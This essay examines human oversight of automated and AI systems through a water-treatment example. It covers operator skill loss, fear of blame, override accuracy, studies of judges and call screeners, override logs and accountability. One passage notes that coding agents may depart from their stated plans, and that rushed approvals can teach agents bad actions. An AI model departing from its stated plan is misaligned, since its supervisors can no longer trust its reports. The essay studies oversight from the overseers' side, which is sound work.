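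An independent display can help when a fault affects the alarms. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the main process readings directly to the control panel and use software displays for detail. In the dosing example, a turbidity meter with its own pipe and screen would still work if the model's data feed froze. She argued for such displays on practical grounds and gave no measurements of how many more faults operators noticed with them.

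### Lost skill

An operator may notice an error and rightly decide to take over, but then control the plant badly. Bainbridge described studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. When the process starts to swing, she will find it hard to tell whether the equipment is faulty or she has misjudged her adjustment.

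Operators who take over suddenly from automation lack up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Without that time, operators have to act on minimal information, often in unusual conditions, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. Some of the operators Bainbridge described could draw on years of manual work, but she worried that later generations would not have those skills.

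Her first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. Half an hour is about 6 per cent of an eight-hour shift, so a plant would lose roughly that share of the automation's savings and bear the cost of any mistakes. Where manual control is too dangerous, operators need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately.

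Bainbridge cited work in which simple pictures were enough to train people to spot some faults that show up in steady readings. Training people to spot faults that appear as changes over time requires a simulator whose readings also change. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of very reliable systems may need the most training, because their ordinary work gives them little practice.

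### Fear of blame

An operator's threshold for overriding an automated decision depends on whose losses she counts. Suppose a wrong decision would cost the company ten times as much as an unnecessary stop. The company would then want her to intervene once the chance that the decision is wrong exceeds about 9 per cent. If she expects her manager to blame her equally for a missed fault and an unnecessary stop, her own threshold may be 50 per cent, and she will let many decisions stand that the company would want her to stop. This can happen even when she judges the process very well, and better displays would not change her choice.

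AI advice can create the opposite incentive. Venger and Dozortsev describe a "motivational trap" for operators whose software gives them recommendations. If an operator rejects good advice or accepts bad advice, she seems to lack skill. If she accepts good advice, the AI has proved to be at least as fast as she is, and perhaps smarter. Only rejecting bad advice makes her look good, which may tempt her to look for reasons to disagree. Venger and Dozortsev base this argument on incentives rather than interviews or experiments, and the strength of the temptation presumably depends on how secure she feels in her job.

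Managers who want better decisions can promise not to punish reasonable interventions, and can judge each one by what the operator knew at the time. The remote operations centre in Chirgwin's hypothetical scenario did this. A company could test the policy by introducing it at some sites before others and comparing how quickly operators respond to the same simulated faults. The number of stops alone would be a poor measure, because it would rise whether operators had become more careful or just less worried about lost production.

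Watching operators more closely may only hide their reluctance to use automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators went back to manual control at night unless a manager was there. Someone reading only the plant's daytime records might have concluded that the operators were content to leave the automation on.

### AI recommendations and agents

Recent systems raise the same problems, but they produce more output and it is less predictable. They also make it harder for operators to form their own view, because the software collects the information, interprets it and proposes an action before they have looked at anything.

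*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested a countermeasure. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, deciding whether to land a probe. All participants studied six charts of a proposed trajectory and recorded a judgement before they saw the AI's. Some also saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry beforehand, and part of this group had to answer questions about it. In one phase, with 90 participants, the AI was always right about the trajectory. In another, also with 90, it was right in 60 per cent of scenarios and failed under a specific condition that participants did not know about.

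People who received the background information made better initial and final judgements. They were also better at recognising where the AI went wrong, and their trust matched its reliability more closely. These results directly support giving operators the context before the recommendation, but the comparison group never saw the background information, so the benefit may have come from having more information and not from the order in which it arrived. The participants were also non-experts with unlimited time. A water company could separate the two explanations by giving every operator the same river data, half of them before they see the model's recommended dose and half after.

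Research with working operators is harder to arrange. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to assess software that advises power-grid operators on what to do if the grid loses a piece of equipment. The method combines questionnaires on trust with measures of mental workload, including heart-rate variation. The paper reports results from one pilot participant, which is enough to find problems with the method but not to estimate how often operators follow bad advice.

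AI agents give their supervisors much more to check than a single dose or switching action. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who oversee agents that write code. To keep up, some treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it has passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time and often give the right answer, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake. An operator who approved a pump schedule after reading only the agent's summary would be taking the same risk.

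Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of supervisors, training in how to recognise fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying work. They base these proposals on earlier research on automation and did not test them on people who supervise agents. The pauses would need to be chosen carefully, because an agent that stopped for confirmation before every minor action would add to the approvals that already tire supervisors.

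Careless supervision may also make the software worse. Developers commonly use people's responses to train AI systems, so a supervisor who approves a bad action without reading it may help teach the agent that the action was acceptable. If a water treatment operator approves a bad dose without checking it on a busy night, the agent could become more likely to choose a similar dose later. Companies that train agents on approvals could reduce this risk by having a second person check a sample of the approvals before training.

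## Do overrides make the decisions better?

Overrides improve a system's decisions if people are right more often than the system in the cases they override. Their skill in other cases makes no difference, because there the system's decision stands. The calculation is

combined accuracy = system accuracy + override rate × (human accuracy − system accuracy)

where the two accuracies in brackets cover only the overridden cases.

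Suppose software at a water plant decides every hour whether treated water is clean enough to send to the town. Over 1,000 hours it makes 900 correct decisions, and in the other 100 hours it sends water that it should have held back. Operators overturn 80 of its decisions to send water. In 30 of those hours the water really is bad, and in the other 50 they hold back good water. The operators are therefore right in 37.5 per cent of the overridden cases and the software in 62.5 per cent:

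0.90 + 0.08 × (0.375 − 0.625) = 0.88

Accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent. It also fell in Sele and Chugunova's experiment when people could intervene.

The same overrides may still be worth having. If sending bad water does 10 units of harm and holding back good water does 1, the software's 100 errors would cause 100 × 10 = 1,000 units of harm without overrides. With them, 70 errors get through and operators spoil 50 good decisions, which causes 700 + 50 = 750 units. The overrides reduce harm by 250 units even though they make the decisions less accurate. They would break even if bad water were only 1.67 times as harmful as a needless hold (50 ÷ 30). At a ratio of ten to one, overrides reduce harm if more than 9 per cent of them are right, and these operators were right in 30 of 80 cases, or 38 per cent.

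A plant should settle these costs before it looks at the results, or managers can pick a ratio that justifies whatever the operators did.

Doses need a slightly different calculation because the operator and the software can both be wrong. The plant can use average error instead of accuracy. When the model recommended 40 milligrams per litre and the water needed 30, the operator entered 34, which cut the error from 10 to 4.

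### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to an override in advisory mode.

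The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

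In one experiment, people received advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, 4 points lower than if they had always followed its advice. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 pictures, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but the experiments did not test this directly.

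Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have missed studies or misread designs, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier, manual review is reassuring. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory.

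The lesson for a water plant is to find out whether the model or the operators set better doses before deciding how freely operators may change them. If a year of jar tests favours the model, operators who adjust every dose will probably make the water worse on average. They would do better to override the model only when they have information it lacks, such as that its meter is dirty. The size of the effect does not carry over to water plants, however, because the participants included students, doctors and people recruited online, and average scores give little weight to the rare, serious failures for which plants keep an override.

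### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how experienced staff handled faulty software at work, which researchers rarely get to observe. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare call screeners a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. Screeners decided whether to send someone to investigate. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down.

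For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions in 11,802 cases.

Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. These choices look sound, because after a visit social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

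The screeners may have judged the family's risk for themselves and disagreed with the score without realising it was faulty. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, so it was not necessarily wrong about the child. The screeners still investigated more than half of the cases that were mistakenly labelled mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. A water treatment plant can copy both conditions by giving operators raw readings and hand samples as well as the model's dose, and by having new staff practise setting doses without the model. A sensor that fails by reporting zero would closely resemble the fault in Allegheny County. But the screeners considered each case before anything happened, so we can't tell from their record how often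 a mine controller would catch a bad route while watching 25 moving trucks.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

The evidence from courts is less favourable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, working paper 2023, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release, or 18 per cent overall.

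A strict judge and a lenient one could both disagree with the algorithm merely because they wanted to release different numbers of people. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Take a judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom miss a court date or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 people with the lowest risk scores would have led to 12 such failures, the judge's own selection has added two. (These figures are illustrative.)

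Across the court, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others and in similar cases, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A plant operator who has just dealt with a blocked mill might similarly overestimate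 the risk of another blockage.

Other courts have produced different results. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed 70 per cent of them but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. An analysis of the trial found that the tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did. When the advice is worse than the person's own judgement, overriding it is unlikely to do harm on average.

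The bail study is a reason not to assume that experienced professionals add accuracy. But judges in that city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and they were predicting what a stranger would do over the following months. A water operator, by contrast, can test the water. Operators may be more like the judges when they forecast something, such as how muddy the river will be tomorrow.

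### Merchants and new products

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested what happened when merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. The overrides cut the profitability of the tool's decisions by 5.77 per cent overall. Merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, for which it had the least past data, but worse with mature and declining products.

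A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for newer products, though merchants may also have heard things from customers that never reached the data. A mine starting on a new ore body, or a water plant in its first spring thaw with a model, similarly has little relevant data. Such a plant might give operators wide limits for overrides at first and narrow them as the model accumulates data. The experiment can't show how wide those limits should be, because a car part that sells badly loses money, whereas a bad chemical dose can make people ill.

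### The missing counterfactual

When a plant operator replaces a dose of 28 with 40, the operator sees how 40 works but not how 28 would have worked. Without that missing result, called the counterfactual, nobody can be certain that the override helped.

Comparing days with overrides to days without them does not show whether the overrides helped, because operators may intervene mainly when conditions are bad. Suppose filtered water averages 0.3 turbidity units on 40 days when operators override the model and 0.1 on 300 days when they do not. If the operators intervened mainly after storms, when the model's own doses would have given 0.5, the overrides made the water clearer, even though it was three times as cloudy as on the other days.

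Courts have the same difficulty because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what they assumed detained defendants would have done if released, from all behaving well to all offending.

The near-random assignment of cases to judges made it possible to narrow the range. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, 14 per cent of those released fail under judges who release 80 per cent, and 15 per cent fail under judges who release 90 per cent. Because the judges receive similar defendants, the lenient judges' results indicate what would happen if the strict judges released more people. Extending the trend suggests that about 16 per cent would fail if everyone went free.

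A plant could use its shift rota in this way, provided the rota is unrelated to the weather. A trusting operator accepts doses that a cautious colleague would have rejected, so the results of those doses give some evidence about the colleague's overrides. With eight operators and a few dozen overrides each, the estimate would be rough.

Plants and mines can also check overrides in ways that courts can't. An operator can compare the automated dose with their own in a jar test, although this would miss slow effects on the filters. When a controller stops a haul truck, engineers can use the recorded positions and speeds to work out whether it would have hit anything, but they have to guess whether the other driver would have braked.

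A plant could run an experiment on small disagreements within safe limits. Each time the operator and the model differ by, say, 2 to 4 milligrams per litre, a random draw would decide whose dose goes to the pump. After 60 disagreements, the plant could compare about 30 of the operator's doses with about 30 of the model's. No plant should use the draw for large disagreements about disinfectant. The operator must be able to refuse the draw when she suspects a fault, and the plant should count her refusals separately.

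### What an override log must hold

One of the scientists and engineers interviewed by Sanderson and colleagues wanted AI systems to track their own use, so that people could compare the scenario the system suggested with the one they chose and "the result we got". The participant thought this would help users trust the system, but the same record is also the starting point for judging overrides.

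| What to record | Example from the water plant | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator saw, and when | Turbidity reading of 2 units at 9.04 am | Later corrections can hide a fault that was visible, or invisible, at the time |
| The system's proposal, its predicted result and the software version | 28 mg per litre, filtered water at 0.1 units | Shows what the operator rejected |
| The operator's decision and what reached the equipment | 40 entered, 40 delivered | Separates a bad decision from a failed command |
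| The reason and the goal | Brown river; keep the water clear | Shows whether the operator disputed the facts or wanted something else |
| An independent check | A jar test of both doses | Stands in for the missing counterfactual |
| The result, after a suitable delay | Laboratory turbidity after two hours; filter condition after three months | A quick result may miss slow damage |

The first row is easy to neglect. The fault in Allegheny County was impossible to reproduce afterwards, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not have done their study if the county had kept only the corrected scores.

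The predicted result helps only if the software predicts well. Staff can check this on the doses they accepted, where they see both the prediction and the outcome. But predictions for rejected doses may be less accurate, since a muddy meter that leads to a bad dose would also lead to a bad prediction.

Recording the goal also helps reviewers avoid judging an override by the wrong criteria. Another CSIRO participant built a system to criteria agreed with a client, but the client ignored its recommendations because the real decisions depended on other criteria. Someone who judged those overrides by the agreed criteria might have called them errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same problem in sentencing, where judges consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. If an operator spends more on chemicals because the hospital needs very clear water, reviewers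 should not count the extra cost against the operator.

The log also has to include decisions that operators accepted, or the plant can't calculate the accuracy of the system alone or of the system and operators combined. Fully checking every accepted dose would be too expensive, so staff can save the readings automatically and investigate a random sample.

### Reading the override rate

Two plants can have the same override rate for opposite reasons. Suppose the automated system at each plant makes 10,000 decisions a year and operators override 100 of them, or 1 per cent.

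| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors that operators correct | 90 | 90 |
| Good decisions that operators spoil | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 910 |
| Errors expected in an audit of 200 accepted decisions | 0.2 | 18 |
| Planted errors that operators would catch, out of 50 | 45 | 4 or 5 |

Plant A has good software and alert operators, while Plant B has poor software and operators who miss most of the software's mistakes. The plants cannot be told apart by their override rates or by the operators' success rate when they step in, which is 90 per cent at both.

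A case audit can show how often accepted decisions are wrong. Staff pick 200 accepted decisions at random and work out what the right decision would have been, preferably without knowing what the software chose. Finding 18 errors would alert Plant B's managers at once. If Plant A's auditors find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of accepted decisions were wrong. That could still mean nearly 150 errors a year, so a plant where errors are dangerous needs a larger audit.

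A clean audit doesn't prove that operators are paying attention. If the software made only ten errors a year, the auditors would probably find nothing even if the operators slept through every shift. Trainers can test operators directly by planting errors, either in a simulator or on a working plant. On a plant in advisory mode, the screen can occasionally show a bad dose that the control system will refuse to send even if the operator accepts it. Trainers should plant subtle faults as well as absurd ones.

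Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested for blind following without planting errors. They built two equally accurate models to score applicants to a selective American university. More than 70 per cent of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. A higher score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission, so the officers were evidently not just following the score.

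A water plant with two equally good dosing models could do the same. If operators' final doses followed whichever model they saw, the operators would not be checking much. If the doses were the same with either model, operators might be forming their own view or ignoring both models, and the plant would need the results in its override log to find out whether this improved the dosing.

Changes in the override rate are as hard to interpret as its level. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) inferred a standard rule from caseworkers' past placements of homeless households in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and they shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it became free. The timing may have had as much to do with staffing as with the quality of the rule. Operators may likewise override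 a pump schedule more often when a spare pump is available, even if the schedule is no worse than usual.

A falling override rate doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, yet misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that judges may follow advice because it gives them less to fear from a mistake. In that study, recommendations to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. A plant whose override rate drops after a well-publicised accident should therefore audit the automated decisions its operators accepted before it credits the software.

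## Who is accountable when a person could have overridden the system?

An operator deserves blame for letting a bad automated decision stand only if she had a fair chance to override it. She must have known, or been in a position to know, that something was wrong. She must also have had enough time, the authority to overrule the system, a working control, and confidence that her employer would not punish her for using it.

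These five conditions spell out the idea, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that blame depends on knowledge and control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Following earlier research, it says effective oversight requires that operators have a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risk. The last of these is necessary for good oversight but not for blame, since an operator who met the other three conditions and did not care is more to blame.

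Accountability is broader than blame. A water plant manager may have to explain a bad chemical dose to the public and correct it, even if the manager was not at fault. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is separate from both and varies by country.

### One wrong dose

Suppose one operator covers three small water plants at night from a control room at one of them. A dosing model at each plant recommends changes, which take effect only if she approves them. At 3 am, a faulty analyser at her own plant shows 2 milligrams per litre of chlorine left in the treated water instead of the usual 1, and the model recommends halving the chlorine dose from 2 milligrams per litre to 1. The water uses up about 1 milligram per litre, so the current dose leaves about 1 and the new one would leave almost nothing.

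The operator approves the change after eight seconds. By the time the day shift finds the mistake, poorly disinfected water has reached 6,000 homes, and the company has to tell people to boil it. Investigators then establish the following facts.

| Party | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (the software supplier) | The model had made the same mistake in tests, and the manual mentions it | Block large cuts in chlorine until a second measurement confirms them |
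| Deployer (the water company) | The manual's warning, and that the night operator receives 96 recommendations in eight hours | Train staff to spot the fault, or add a second person |
| Supervisor | Operators had rejected fewer doses since he began circulating a monthly list of who rejected the most | Stop circulating the list |
| Operator | The reading had doubled within a minute, although nobody had changed the dose | Test a sample by hand, which takes five minutes |

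The operator had the authority to reject any dose, and the reject button worked. She also had time to check this dose, because the plant would have kept the previous dose while she tested the water. But the system made 96 recommendations in eight hours, one every five minutes, so testing every dose would have taken her whole shift. She had to recognise which doses to test, and her training had not covered faulty analysers. The supervisor's list also gave her a reason to approve.

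The operator still bears some of the blame, because anyone approving a change as drastic as halving the disinfectant should look at the recent readings first. The company's share seems larger, because its managers had months to act on a written warning. The supplier knew about a dangerous fault but only warned of it in the manual, although the software could have blocked it. The supervisor made things harder for operators who rejected a dose, even though doing so was part of their job. Another investigator might weigh these failings differently, but would miss most of them by relying on the approval record alone, since it lists only the operator's name.

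One party's blame can increase without reducing another's, even though a court may divide damages into percentages. If investigators later learned that the supplier had hidden other test failures, the supplier would be more to blame, but the supervisor would be no less to blame for the list.

Small changes to the case would greatly change how much the operator is to blame. If she had received ten recommendations that night, had practised with faulty analysers and had never seen a list, all five conditions would hold and she would be largely to blame. If she had rejected the dose but a software fault had sent it to the pump anyway, she would not be to blame for it. The same is true of a drone pilot whose switch does nothing because the radio link is down.

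Safety investigators sometimes separate a person's failings from those of the job with a substitution test, in which they ask whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same. The water company could put 20 of its operators through the same night in a simulator, with the same workload and training. If 17 approved the dose, replacing the operator would achieve little. If only two did, she fell well below the usual standard. Operators would probably be more careful in a simulator than at 3 am, so the first result would be stronger evidence than the second.

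### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

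One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. They then made the accident worse by reducing the emergency cooling, which was reasonable given what they mistakenly believed about the plant's condition. Elish describes how early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors.

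She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. EDPS attributes their response partly to poor understanding of the automation and too little preparation for flying without it. The pilots had working controls and full authority to use them, but they lacked the knowledge they needed and had only minutes to acquire it.

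Operators can also be at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As EDPS recounts, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. They also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers kept watching the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

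The driver was less clearly blamed unfairly than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have looked up. But her guilt does not excuse Uber's poor precautions. The company gave one person the job of watching a car that rarely needed her, and it had good reason, from research on vigilance, to expect her attention to lapse.

EDPS recommends that investigators change what they ask after an accident. If a controller misses a critical alert, they should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and how well the procedures and displays worked. This is sensible advice for preventing the next accident, but applied without limit it could excuse an operator who saw the danger clearly and ignored it, so the five conditions must also be able to count against that operator.

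### When oversight protects a bad system

An oversight rule can do harm before any accident happens. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or recommend a human check on government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify flawed algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff.

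This could happen even if operators are fairly good at their job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dosing model makes 100 serious errors a year, and a regulator would normally refuse to allow it until the supplier had cut them to 20. The company promises that an operator will approve every dose, so the regulator lets the model run as it is. The operators catch 60 errors and 40 reach the water, twice as many as if the regulator had not relied on the promise of oversight.

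But if the regulator would have allowed the flawed model anyway, the same operators would have prevented 60 errors. Green's argument therefore depends on whether oversight rules make agencies accept systems they would otherwise reject or improve. His evidence on that point is weaker than his evidence that people are poor overseers, since researchers can rarely observe what an agency would have done under a different rule. Most of his evidence also concerns public administration and courts, not industrial control rooms.

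EDPS shares Green's worry and warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect staff to catch its errors. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The system's providers assumed that doctors would notice bad recommendations, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge them.

The EDPS paper lists 12 false assumptions behind weak oversight. Two are that a system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for and that it will hand over control when something unusual happens. Three others are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

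The other seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation does not influence human judgement, and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. They assume that operators have the authority to decide and a usable way to override the system. They also expect people and machines to do better together, explanations to improve oversight, and oversight to make up for a system's defects.

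Several of these assumptions failed in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. It would be unfair to blame an adviser for the algorithm's classifications if she was forbidden to override them, even if the official procedure named her as the human check.

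Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generate debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, and EDPS says they had the power and understanding to override them in theory. The problem under the five conditions was different here, because management set targets for the number of notices issued and an employee who stopped to check each notice risked a penalty.

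EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they cannot show how often oversight fails, only that an organisation can make an override ineffective without changing the software. EDPS also describes an experiment that is consistent with this, which the European Commission's research service ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

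Green would shift the burden of proof from the operator to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both. A water company could adapt this by showing its regulator how many planted errors its night staff catch at their normal workload.

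Airport security already gathers evidence of this kind. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images screeners check, then tells them whether they caught each one. The results let managers see, before an emergency, how reliable their screeners are as a safeguard.

EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. If two operators each miss 30 per cent of bad doses and judge them independently, only 9 per cent will get past both. This works best when neither can see the other's answer, because a second operator who sees an approval may repeat it, which would put another name on the record without adding much safety.

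### The case for naming someone

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that a human in the loop can spot and correct a system's misbehaviour, and can also serve as an "accountable entity" who bears the consequences of mistakes and so has an incentive to minimise them. He finds it hard to think of an alternative to holding a person accountable until there is a way to punish algorithms.

A serious reply to critics of human oversight is that clear accountability can make people more careful. An operator who knows her name will be on the record may well test the water before she halves the chlorine. If suppliers, managers and operators can all blame one another, a company may leave a known fault in place for years.

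Rahwan's case for the incentive is an argument, not an experimental result. The incentive works only if the accountable person can reduce the risk. Threatening to fire the operator will not give her more than five minutes for each recommendation. The threat may make matters worse if she rejects sound doses to protect herself, or approves every dose because the supervisor counts rejections.

The accountable person doesn't have to be the operator. Rahwan's examples include a drone operator in a tight control loop and the programmers of a driverless car, whose loop lasts for years. The water company could name as accountable the manager who decides how many people work at night and whether the model is fit to use, because that manager has the time and authority to fix the conditions that made the mistake likely. The operator could still be accountable for what she can control, such as checking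 any recommendation to halve the chlorine.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, for judging whether an arrangement leaves anyone properly in charge. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people agreed on its importance more easily than on its meaning.

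The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A driverless truck at least partly meets this condition if it slows down for the same reasons a responsible mine manager would want it to, such as a person on the road. Nobody has to intervene at that moment. The chlorine model fails the condition because it cut the dose in response to a false reading, although its owners added chlorine mainly to keep the water safe.

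The tracing condition requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The water company may fail this condition too, even with the operator's name on the approval. Suppose the supplier's engineers understood the fault but believed their responsibility ended when they delivered the software. The company's managers accepted responsibility for the water but had never read the warning. The operator knew that people would blame her but did not know how the model treated a faulty analyser. No single person had both the necessary knowledge and the responsibility. The company could fix this by training a manager to understand the model's known faults and giving that person the power to switch it off.

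The two conditions explain why an override is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. They are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A mine's production manager may want a truck to keep moving while a surveyor beside the road wants it to stop. The tracking condition alone does not determine whose reasons should count. Measuring tracking would also require testing the system in many situations, since one good decision could be luck.

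### How far a developer's responsibility extends

Developers disagree about where their responsibility ends. Accountability came up in 13 of the 21 interviews that Sanderson and colleagues held at CSIRO. One participant, who worked on drones and other autonomous systems, said the creator of a technology "is as responsible for what happens" to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another asked who would be responsible when a wrong prediction caused a loss, and wanted a framework to settle it.

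A third participant took nearly the opposite view, saying that developers did not control whether a system still worked in ten years, "and we shouldn't really care about it". A fourth thought accountability for outcomes did not apply to projects still in research and development.

Another participant's experience partly supports the disclaimer. Developers can attach cautions about the data and assumptions behind a model, but they have very little control over whether users follow them. If a water company ignored clear instructions and used a supplier's river model on seawater, it would be unfair to blame the supplier.

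But developers control a lot before they hand a system over. They can build in limits, display warnings where operators will see them, and make the software switch to advisory mode if nobody has recalibrated it for a year. A developer who expects the model to become inaccurate within ten years can plan for it. The chlorine supplier could not control who worked the night shift, but it knew about the fault and could have blocked the dose. The research exemption is also weaker once a prototype adjusts real equipment, because a town drinks the water even if the project is still at the research stage.

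Sanderson and colleagues point out that responsibility is even harder to divide between supplier and user when a system keeps learning after release. If a dosing model learns from six months of a plant's own readings and then makes a new kind of mistake, the supplier chose how it would learn, but the plant provided the data. Saved versions of the model would at least let investigators find out when its behaviour changed.

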